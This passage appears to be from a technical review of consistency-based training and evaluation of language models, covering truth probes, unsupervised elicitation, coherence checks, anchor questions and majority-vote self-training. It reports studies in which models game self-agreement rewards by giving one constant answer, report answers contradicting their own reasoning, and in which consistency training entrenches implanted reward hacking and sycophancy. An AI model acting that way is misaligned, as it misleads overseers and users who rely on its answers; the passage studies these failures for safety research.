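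A second theorem extends this to probes that output intermediate probabilities. If p⁺ and p⁻ are replaced with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on every question where the probe disagrees with an arbitrary target, the probe gives the target's answers. Its score does not change under a slightly corrected version of the loss.

A language model trained on such a loss could use the same freedom in its own answers. It could reduce a question and its negation to one form, so that "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail to pass?" both become the first question. It could then give that question any answer and reverse the answer for the negated version. Paraphrases can be reduced to one form in the same way. This requires only a good grasp of language, which these models have.

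The theorems show that wrong solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They took movie reviews that the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at sorting the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

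In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual review poorly. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text, rather than her opinion. Under either explanation, the probes were tracking something other than the truth.

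When several solutions satisfy the loss equally well, training tends to find the most prominent feature. In Burns and colleagues' original tests, that feature was often close to the truth, but their comparison suggests that consistency contributed little to this. A standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, without any consistency loss, reached 70.1% accuracy, about one point lower than the method trained for consistency.

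### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to reduce the freedom with a second requirement, mutual predictability. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a language model finds predictable from one another. To score a set, the researchers hide one label at a time, show the model all the other labelled examples, and ask how probable the hidden label is. The total score is

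U = α × Σ log P(label of example i | all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets how heavily predictability counts. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be right. The search starts with a handful of random labels, typically eight. It adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions this causes, and usually keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it sometimes accepts a worse score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

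Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. One pair consists of the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse claim. The other consists of the claim that hacking unit tests (the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code and its reverse. There are 16 ways to label the four statements as true or false, but only 4 if exactly one statement in each pair must be true. Two of these are mixed, with one favouring honesty and hacking and the other favouring lying and correct code. No single idea of harmlessness fits both judgements in a mixed labelling, which lowers its mutual predictability. The remaining two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and hacking. The model assigns a higher probability to the first because it matches the model's existing concept of harmlessness.

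Models trained on the labels found this way judged 77.0% of solutions to school maths problems correctly, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels and 67.0% for contrast-consistent search. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9%, 92.0% and 63.0%.

Logical consistency played a small part in this success, which Wen and colleagues credit mostly to mutual predictability. When the task was to label which of two replies was more helpful, the search without consistency rules almost always collapsed to giving every example the same label. Such labels are very predictable but useless. On the misconception questions, this collapse was rare, and dropping the rules made the results only moderately worse. The rules mainly prevent collapse, while the model's own concepts determine which of the remaining labellings is selected.

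The trained relations therefore still leave open which concept the labels track. Any concept that is natural to the model and lets it predict each label from the rest can score well. Wen and colleagues tested a concept that was unnatural to the model, a preference for poems that mention the sun, and their method did no better than chance at recovering it. That failure is harmless, since nobody would expect a model to guess such a preference. A concept that is close to the truth but easier for the model to use, such as what most people would call true, is more worrying. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that datasets may contain features that are more salient to the model than truth and that humans cannot detect. The labels would then look tidy and predictable, and nobody would know that they tracked the wrong concept.

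### Agreement in every small group

A model can also contradict itself in a way that no small group of questions reveals. Suppose it gives Ann, Ben and Carl each a 50% chance of having attended a meeting, and is certain of three further statements:

- Exactly one of Ann and Ben attended.
- Exactly one of Ben and Carl attended.
- Exactly one of Ann and Carl attended.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. For example, the first two are true if Ann and Carl attended and Ben stayed away. If the first two are true and Ann attended, Ben did not, so Carl did. If Ann stayed away, Ben attended, so Carl did not. Either way, Ann and Carl both attended or both stayed away, which contradicts the third statement.

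At most two of the statements can be true at once, so a bettor can sell a third of a unit on each at the model's price of 1. The bettor collects 1 and pays out at most 2/3, for a guaranteed profit of 1/3 per unit staked. This contradiction is huge by the standards of Andrews and Sarkar's measurements. Yet the model's answers are consistent when a tester asks about two people at a time. For Ann and Ben, the model gives probability 0 to both attending and 1 to at least one attending, so the and-or relation holds: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0. The probability of Ben attending given that Ann did is 0, so the conditional relation also holds: 0.5 × 0 = 0.

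The double conditional is the only relation in Paleka and colleagues' benchmark that involves a third event. For Ann, Ben and Carl, it requires 0.5 × 0 × (any number) to equal the chance that all three attended, which is also 0, so the model's answers pass. The model is locally coherent on these groups but not globally coherent, because no probability distribution over who attended fits all its answers.

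Checking larger groups of statements doesn't solve the problem in general. If 101 people are arranged in a ring and the model is certain that exactly one person in each neighbouring pair attended, attenders and absentees would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number. But any 100 of the 101 statements can be true together, so a tester who checked 100 at a time would never find a contradiction. The guaranteed profit also shrinks to 1/101 per unit staked, which makes the error harder to distinguish from rounding or noise.

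Dragonevskiy explains why it is hard to avoid the problem by checking all the answers at once. For groups of a fixed size, the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of questions, because each group needs only a small calculation. Checking all the answers together is NP-complete, a result Dragonevskiy takes from Georgakopoulos and colleagues and from Pitowsky. If the answers are coherent, a short proof of it exists, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from the number of possible worlds, which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a hundred unrelated yes-or-no events.

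Andrews and Sarkar could check whole collections of answers because the structure of their events leaves few possible outcomes. The next day's return falls in one of four ranges, and four days of returns have 256 possible combinations. This also let them measure how much the smaller checks miss. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, first separately and then jointly, for example whether both would fall sharply on the same day. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit of about 0.002 in their original one-stock test.

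Some of that rise is automatic, because extra questions can only add opportunities for a bettor. The study therefore also compared sets of eight questions each. In some sets, the joint questions together covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, which ties their probabilities to that event's. In other sets, the joint questions were scattered. The bettor's profit was about 0.001 higher on the connected sets. The models in this study had not been trained on particular relations, but the result confirms that a real model's answers can look more coherent when the questions are loosely connected than when they are tightly connected.

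### Coherent false accounts

When answers lack global coherence, a tester who happened to ask the right group of questions would expose the error. No group of questions can expose a coherent false account this way, because its answers agree perfectly with one another even though they describe a world that isn't the real one. Dragonevskiy's example is a coherent flat-earther, whom no bettor can exploit using logic alone.

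Training a model on more consistency relations cannot guarantee true answers. A consistency relation must hold in every possible world, because people use it without knowing the answers. A model that answers every question as if one particular possible world were the real one therefore satisfies every such relation, including those nobody has thought of yet. With 20 logically independent yes-or-no questions, there are 1,048,576 possible worlds, and the answers from all but one of them include at least one error.

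A false account can also be mostly true. Suppose a model is wrong about whether a new drug damages the liver, but right about everything else. It would give a low probability to liver damage in next year's trial, a high probability to approval, and a suitably lower probability to approval if the trial finds damage. These probabilities are consistent with each other and with ordinary chemistry and geography. Nobody would discover the error until they tested the patients' blood.

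Farquhar and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Their prompt showed Alice identifying the topic of a text correctly unless it was a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's wrong answers on companies while still doing well on other topics. Other methods that don't use labels were less affected, but the activations still showed separate clusters for Alice's view.

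Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more relations would eliminate crude distractions like "Banana", but not features that represent what someone believes. Representing different people's beliefs helps a language model predict what they write, and those beliefs can satisfy the same relations as knowledge. Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, given how many political groups, cultures and famous people a model has to represent. Even with a short list, researchers would need something other than consistency to tell which feature represented the truth.

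### Anchor questions

The missing information has to come from an anchor question, one whose correct answer people know independently of the model. How much an anchor contributes depends on how much people can infer from its answer using the relations. This can be a lot, as an example from software testing shows.

Around 1990 the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test certain programs mainly against their own answers, without a second, trusted program for comparison. One of their tests is for linear functions. Consider functions that take three bits, such as 101, and return one bit. There are 8 possible inputs and so 2⁸ = 256 functions. The relation is

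f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

where the inputs are added bit by bit and 1 + 1 counts as 0. Only 8 of the 256 functions satisfy it for every x and y. Each of them adds up a fixed selection of the three bits, and there are 2³ = 8 selections, including the empty one, which always returns 0.

Three well-chosen anchors are now enough to determine the function. Suppose we know that f(100) = 1, f(010) = 1 and f(001) = 0. Each anchor halves the number of remaining functions, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, leaving only the function that adds the first two bits. We can then work out that f(111) = 1 + 1 + 0 = 0 without looking it up. An anchor at 000 would be useless, since all 8 functions return 0 for it, and one at 110 would add nothing once we knew f(100) and f(010). With 100 bits, 100 well-chosen anchors would determine about 10³⁰ answers.

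Here, passing the local checks also guarantees a global property, unlike in the case of Ann, Ben and Carl. If a function passes the check on 99% of randomly chosen pairs x and y, it must agree with a single linear function on at least 99% of all inputs.

Training a model on this relation would therefore do no harm. If the model satisfies the relation everywhere and gets the anchors right, all its other answers are right too, whatever its reasons for giving them. Goodhart's law does not apply here because a perfect score on the measure guarantees that the goal is met.

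Correct answers to the anchors guarantee a correct function only if the function is linear on every input. With 100 bits, a model could compute the wrong linear function and memorise the correct answers to the 100 anchors. Random checks would almost never hit one of those exceptions. A tester can catch this by disguising the anchors. To test f(100…0), the tester picks a random input r, asks for f(r) and f(r + 100…0) in separate sessions, and adds the two answers. If the function is linear and correct, the sum equals the known value of f(100…0). Neither question looks like an anchor, so the memorised answers don't help, and the sum reveals the error.

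Each anchor settles much less under the relations in forecasting benchmarks. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways that satisfy the negation relation, and each anchor settles only one question and its negation. Adding "and", "or" and all the other logical relations still leaves 1,024 consistent ways to answer. The anchors would then settle the compound questions too, but we would still need one for each of the ten original questions, which are the ones we wanted to ask the model.

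Some difficult subjects do have structure that connects known answers to unknown ones. In a formal mathematical proof, the rules of inference connect the axioms to the theorem. In chess, the value of a position to the player to move is the best value any legal move can secure. Since finished games have known results, this rule fixes the value of every position under perfect play. But there are far too many positions to check, and small violations can add up. If evaluations may drift by 0.01 per move on a scale from −1 to 1, a position 80 moves from the end could be wrong by 0.8. Dragonevskiy proves a similar bound for chains of deduction, in which doubt about the conclusion can grow by a fixed amount at every step.

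Most questions people would want to ask a superhuman model have less structure than chess. If relations and anchors together fix an answer, that answer already follows from what people know, even if working it out would take them too long. But nothing people know today logically determines whether a treaty will last ten years, or whether a suspect would offend again if released. However many anchors they collect from history and settled cases, both yes and no will still be consistent with all of them.

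Developers can still hope that a model that answers easy questions truthfully will do the same on hard ones. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, a post about the 2026 study of salient features, describes two ways to use labelled easy questions for this purpose. The first finds several candidate predictors on the hard questions without labels, then selects the one that does best on the easy questions. The second trains on both kinds at once, using labels for the easy questions and a score that needs no labels for the hard ones. Both helped only partially. Truthful answers to the easy questions do not logically guarantee truthful answers to the hard ones, because a coherent false account can agree with the truth on every easy question and differ from it only where nobody can check.

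## What happens when models are rewarded for agreeing with themselves

The simplest consistency relation is that a model should give the same answer when asked the same question again. Developers have optimised for this relation harder than for any other, because it lets them train models on maths and science problems without an answer key. Experiments with this kind of training show which solutions it finds in practice, which the theorems about wrong solutions could not establish. In many of these experiments, accuracy rises at first, sometimes as much as it would in training with the correct answers, and then collapses if training continues.

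### Voting in place of an answer key

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for matching its own majority vote. Each training step works like this:

1. Take a small batch of problems, here 16, and have the model solve each one 32 times.
2. Extract the final answer from each attempt and treat the commonest answer to each problem as its label.
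3. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that ends in this answer and 0 to every other attempt.
4. Adjust the model so that the rewarded attempts become more probable, then start again with new problems and new votes.

One of the problems asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is 8. Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts end in 8, 10 end in 9 and the rest are scattered. The vote picks 8, so training raises the success rate from 44% although nobody supplied the answer. If 14 attempts had ended in 9 and 10 in 8, the same procedure would have trained the model to answer 9.

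### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, on three sets of problems in separate runs. They tested it on recent American competition problems that were not in the training sets. When trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or on 919 older AIME competition problems, the model peaked at about the same accuracy as when it was trained with correct labels, roughly double its starting accuracy.

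On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of what correct labels eventually achieved, and then fell sharply. The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model's answers to the same problem now almost always matched. By step 1,200 it answered 1 to every problem and surrounded the answer with meaningless text. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed even on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

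A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the full reward on every problem by giving the same answer to everything. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that harder problems speed up the collapse into this behavior, because they are easier to abandon than to solve. When they trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO dataset, the model did not collapse in three passes. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. These findings suggest that such rewards may be less reliable on questions too hard for people to mark, which is where some people hope to use them.

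Known answers helped prevent the damage. With correct labels for 1% of DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked and stop training there. The labelled problems are anchor questions, although the team used them only to decide when to stop. Liao and colleagues gave extra votes to attempts whose answers matched the output of a computer program written to check them. On AIME problems from 2024, this raised a small maths model's accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8%. Shafayat's team also stabilised training without known answers by collecting votes from the original model once and using the results as fixed labels.

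In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with the majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The researchers looked at its attempts at two problems at step 846. The first problem was to find how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water for a given concentration, and the model correctly worked out 68.4 g. The second was to find the top speed of a wheel turned by a constant torque τ₀ against friction, and the model correctly derived τ₀/k. In both attempts it then gave 0 as the final answer, and it earned the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

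The model could still solve these problems, but it no longer reported the solutions. Its reasoning plainly contradicted its final answers, though a tester who compared only the answers would have found them perfectly consistent.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model rewarded by majority voting could earn the reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. They proposed rewarding attempts whose intermediate steps point steadily towards their own final answer. But they measure this with the model's own probabilities, so a model that rates 0 as the most likely answer at every step would still get the top score for consistency. They rely on a separate exploration bonus to keep answers varied.

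The results also depend on the starting model. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only maths-specialised models made lasting gains from majority voting, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse. A Llama model of the same size did benefit once the researchers trained it on worked solutions, and it gained more if they first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

### Why the commonest answer becomes certain

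He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that majority-vote training drives the probability of the initially commonest answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is true. Let p be the model's current probability of giving that answer. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving far from existing behaviour. If a round of training fully optimised the reward under this penalty, the new probability would be

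p′ = p e^(1/β) / ( p e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the commonest answer by e^(1/β), and the other answers shrink in proportion. Suppose β is 1, so the factor is about 2.72, and the commonest answer is wrong but only slightly ahead of the correct one:

| Round | Commonest answer (wrong) | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
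| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

This factor does not depend on evidence about the answer, unlike the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, so the model becomes more certain without new information about the question.

The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that every step makes this answer more probable. The first assumption is likely to hold when there are many attempts per question. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, so it takes longer than the table suggests.

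He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards for agreement or confidence. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model on 25 maths problems one at a time, with a reward based on confidence rather than a vote. The model switched between right and wrong on only 3 problems, and on the other 22 it became more confident in the answer it initially preferred.

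Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From the Inside Out* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems. Agreement between attempts rose much faster with majority voting than with correct labels, but accuracy levelled off around step 125. Majority voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while correct labels raised it to 62.7%. The comparison favours correct labels because the model was tested on the same problems whose answers it had trained on, but majority voting still failed to produce the right answer on many problems.

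### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training on majority votes can correct a wrong majority, so it must do more than make each answer more certain. He and colleagues themselves trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the rewarded attempt was mostly wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside its training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen.

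Training calculates a gradient for each problem, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase the reward. It then adds up the gradients of a whole batch and makes one change to the parameters, which all the problems share. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. A wrong label therefore hardly affects the answer to its own problem, and the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors from many of them add up.

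Suppose each of 400 problems contributes a gradient of length 1. Gradients from correct labels share a small component, because careful reasoning helps with most problems. If that component has length 0.15, close to what Wilson's team measured in one model, it adds up to 60 over the batch. Suppose also that 40 labels are wrong and each adds an error of length 1. These errors mostly cancel if they point in unrelated directions, adding up to only about √40, or 6, but they add up to 40 if they all point the same way.

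More generally, unrelated errors grow with the square root of the batch size, while the shared part of the correct gradients grows in proportion to it. A large enough batch will then point in nearly the right direction however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, some misdirection remains at any batch size. Relative to the correct update, it levels off at

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √( ρ_e / ρ_g )

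Here ε is the share of problems with a wrong label, s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the errors and the correct gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the errors and the correct gradients each line up across problems. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are as long and as well aligned as the correct gradients, the misdirection stays at half the length of the correct update.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct labels, within the margin of error. They also corrupted correct rewards, either at random or by a rule based on response length. The table shows how closely the corrupted update matched the correct one in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. Values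 slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped according to length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

This is strong evidence that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. The training results also fit this. Qwen3-4B-Base started with a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a standard maths test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as chance would produce.

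The two kinds of training weren't equivalent, though, even if each step went in a good direction. On the full test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with majority voting, and to 84.5% after training with correct labels. The training runs were also short and used only one model. Over the nine steps the researchers examined, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

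Wilson and colleagues predict that majority voting will fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions, and where training repeats the same problems until errors on them accumulate. Repetition can't explain the collapse on DAPO, because accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, and a full pass through the data takes almost 1,100 steps at 16 problems per step. Small batches may have contributed. Wilson's team estimated, for a different model, that the shared part of the correct gradients starts to dominate only when a batch has around 40 to 50 problems.

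Their explanation suggests how a collapse could accelerate. Answering "1" to everything is an error in the same direction on every problem. Once "1" wins the vote on enough problems, the wrong labels reinforce one another instead of cancelling. Nobody has measured the gradients during such a collapse, so this remains a guess.

### Models with implanted faults

Consistency training can also affect how a model behaves. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and produced 108 versions with deliberately implanted faults. There were four kinds of fault:

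- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how someone grades the model's work
- emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour that develops after narrow training, for example on risky financial advice
- spurious correlations, or relying on a misleading cue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review
- sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong

In one experiment meant to produce sycophancy, models were trained on conversations in which users proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The trained models also confirmed wrong proposals, such as 8 for 48 and 18, where the right answer is 6.

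Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods. Five of them generate new training examples from the model's own answers:

- pick the most confident of three answers
- pick the best of several answers produced by different sampling procedures, using a separate ranking model
- keep answers that agree across formats, such as plain text and step-by-step reasoning
- have the model revise its own draft
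- have the model score its own answer

The other two methods train a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. Bias-augmented consistency training matches the model's answers, and activation consistency training matches its internal activations. The table gives the share of runs, across all methods, in which the fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for these two methods.

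| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Change with activation training | Change with bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Earlier researchers had used the last two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the different result to the models' starting point. Ordinary models usually answer well when a prompt contains no misleading cue, so they have a good answer to copy. The models in this study were often sycophantic even without the cue, and training then spread the sycophancy.

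Africa and Mani define η(s) as the probability that an answer with score s shows a given fault. They prove that if η(s) rises with the score, choosing the highest-scoring of k answers makes the fault more common, and more so as k grows. If η(s) falls with the score, the fault becomes less common. Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones. One random answer shows the fault 40% of the time. With three answers, there is a 7-in-8 chance that at least one scores high, so the chosen answer shows the fault 55% of the time.

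In most of the models, however, the score hardly predicted the fault. The curves for η(s) varied by less than 10 points, so selection should have made little difference. In a test on reward hacking, generating a single answer worked about as well as, or better than, generating several and choosing among them.

Africa and Mani retrained each model on one of its own ordinary answers to each prompt, without scoring or selecting the answers. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment in 80%, though by only 0.8 points. Much of the apparent benefit of the consistency methods therefore seems to come from retraining on the model's own outputs, not from agreement. Almost any further training might also weaken a fault that training introduced only recently.

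Sycophancy behaved differently. Plain retraining barely changed it (−0.7 points), while picking the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and self-revision raised it by 7.8. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to selection and scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the flat curves, and they leave the full cause open. They also found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. A fault that always takes the same form resembles the most common answer in a majority vote, so training for agreement can easily strengthen it.

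It's unclear how far these results apply to models in everyday use. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a comparison group of base Llama models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, but by close to zero in their instruction-tuned versions. Implanted faults may also be easier or harder to remove than natural ones. More worryingly, in a separate safety test, compliance with harmful requests increased after consistency training in 489 of 494 runs, although the average score was still low, at 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

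### Relations between different questions

Checks that compare answers to different, related questions can rule out some of these collapses. If a model gives every event a probability of 0, it gives 0 to both an event and its negation, and the two don't add up to 1. Paraphrase checks would not detect this, because the model also answers "0" to the reworded question.

A numerical relation between answers can rule out some constant answers and still allow others. For example, at the same concentration, 200 g of water needs twice as much sucrose as 100 g. A model that answers 1 when asked how much sucrose each needs breaks this rule, but a model that answers 0 both times obeys it, since twice 0 is 0. A developer who adds relations may therefore only replace one degenerate solution with another, such as the evasive answer of 50% to every question.

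The theorem about the most common answer doesn't directly apply to related questions either, because it concerns repeated attempts at a single question. Training on two related questions could correct a wrong answer by making it agree with a right one, which a vote on a single question can't do. But the model would earn the same reward for changing the right answer to agree with the wrong one.

The gradient explanation gives a more general reason for caution, because it depends on errors being specific to individual problems. Wilson and colleagues tested it only with rewards for answers to single questions. A coherent false account produces related errors on many questions, and these are more likely than scattered arithmetic mistakes to push the model in the same direction.

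## Whether coherence spreads from trained relations to untrained ones

Developers can only train on the consistency relations they think of, so they need to know whether a model that learns those also becomes more coherent on others. Pres and colleagues suggest that it might, just as training on a limited set of instructions taught language models to follow instructions in general. They did not test this, but other researchers have, with mixed results. Much depends on how much the test differed from the training. Some researchers changed only the questions, others changed the wording or the logical form, and two projects measured relations that the method had not targeted.

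### New questions under the same relation

Gains in coherence usually carry over to new questions. *Self-CTRL* trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and to state that chance for 50 of them. For another 40 coins, it rewarded the model when its stated chance matched its flips. On the last 10 coins, which were left out of this matching, the R² between statements and flips (1 would be a perfect match) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true chances of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. The statements matched the true chances of the 10 coins about as well, at 0.63. The reward training changed only the statements, and the model had learned its flips from correct data, so statements that agreed with the flips were usually right.

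Agreement between answers to reworded questions spreads less strongly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes training models that look up documents before answering, with a reward for giving similar answers to reworded questions. Training on one collection of questions raised the consistency score on another from 53.2 to 56.8 but lowered accuracy there from 61.0 to 57.0. With the two collections swapped, consistency rose from 62.8 to 69.5 and accuracy stayed the same.

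In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), whether consistency spread to other datasets depended on how much of the model the training could change. The researchers trained two Llama models on rewordings from one dataset and tested them on three others. Consistency on those three hardly changed with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone, but it improved markedly with ordinary fine-tuning.

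### New words and new logical forms

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) kept the relation the same and changed the vocabulary. It gave models a shuffled list of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. It then reshuffled the list, reworded some of the facts in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and asked again, which should not change the answer. The lists covered between 4 and 1,024 people.

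In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on ordering words other than "in front of" and "behind", which were held out. One version used supervised training on correct answers, with an added penalty when the model's answers to two presentations of the same question disagreed. This version got a perfect score on the words used in training. On the held-out pair, its two answers agreed 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% before training.

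Reinforcement learning worked much better. Each answer earned 1 point for being correct, plus a bonus, weighted by one half, for agreement across four presentations of the same problem. On twelve held-out sets of ordering words, agreement rose from 60.0% to 83.5%, and accuracy on the original presentation rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Jiang and Zhai chose the better of two runs by its agreement on the same held-out words. Correct answers always agree, so the points for correctness could also explain much of the gain. The improvement did not hold on long lists. With 256 or more people, the model's answers about "in front of" and "behind" agreed less often than they would have if it had answered yes or no at random in its usual proportions.

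Whether a model applies a rule to new cases can depend on how varied its training examples are. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". They then named a new father and child and had the models complete the reverse statement. With 10,000 groups of people in the training data, the models got 13.5% of these right when each group was described in one paragraph, and 95% when each was described in ten differently worded paragraphs. With only 2,000 groups, the models learned to reverse the facts they had memorised but could not do the same for new people.

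Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, trained models on 1,500 reasoning problems whose rules all had the form "if A, then B". For testing, they wrote 900 new problems of this kind and four rewritten versions of each. One version turned "if A, then B" into "either A is false or B is true", one added double negations, one used De Morgan's laws (which turn "not both" into "at least one is not"), and one combined all three.

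LoGIST first converts each problem into a decision diagram, a chart of the yes-or-no facts that determine the answer. Logically equivalent problems produce the same diagram. A separate network turns the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model can use in several of its layers while it reasons. The table gives averages over the four rewritten versions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Inconsistency is the share of problems where rewriting changed the model's answer. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods.

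| Training | Inconsistency without diagrams | Inconsistency with diagrams | Accuracy without diagrams | Accuracy with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20.3% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| PPO | 31.0% | 15.3% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| GRPO | 35.6% | 19.8% | 61.2% | 65.8% |

The diagrams roughly halved inconsistency under reinforcement learning and helped less under supervised training. These results compare the same training with and without diagrams, so they don't show how much training improved the models' consistency overall. Liu and colleagues trained the models on correct answers and supplied the logical structure, rather than using a consistency loss on the models' answers.

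Some of the agreement is also built into the input. The model gets the same diagram for a problem and its rewritten version, much as Leela's encoding gives its network nearly the same input when White and Black swap places. But the model still has to learn to use the diagram. When Liu and colleagues simply wrote the diagram into the prompt as text during supervised training, inconsistency on the mixed version rose from 19.0% to 21.3%.

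### Patching a forecaster

Paleka and colleagues tested whether improving one relation helps with different ones. They did not train a model. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, corrects the forecasts of an existing one, GPT-4o-mini, like this:

1. Take a question and generate the related questions for a chosen relation, such as the question's negation.
2. Ask the model each question separately.
3. Work out the coherent prices that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit, and use the new price of the original question as the forecast.

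For paraphrase, the third step averages the two forecasts on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The patched forecaster gives about 55% to the first question and 65% to the second, so its forecasts for equivalent questions still differ. To address this, Paleka and colleagues patched the patched forecaster, up to four layers deep.

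Each layer multiplies the cost. Patching on all ten relations at depth four would cost an estimated $2,500 per question, so the researchers tried only negation, paraphrase, those two together, and expected evidence. For expected evidence, they applied the patch up to four times in a row, with a new piece of possible evidence each time, instead of stacking layers. The table shows the average arbitrage profit on questions from news articles, before patching and after four rounds.

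| Relation measured | Unpatched | Patched on negation | Patched on paraphrase | Patched on both | Patched on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
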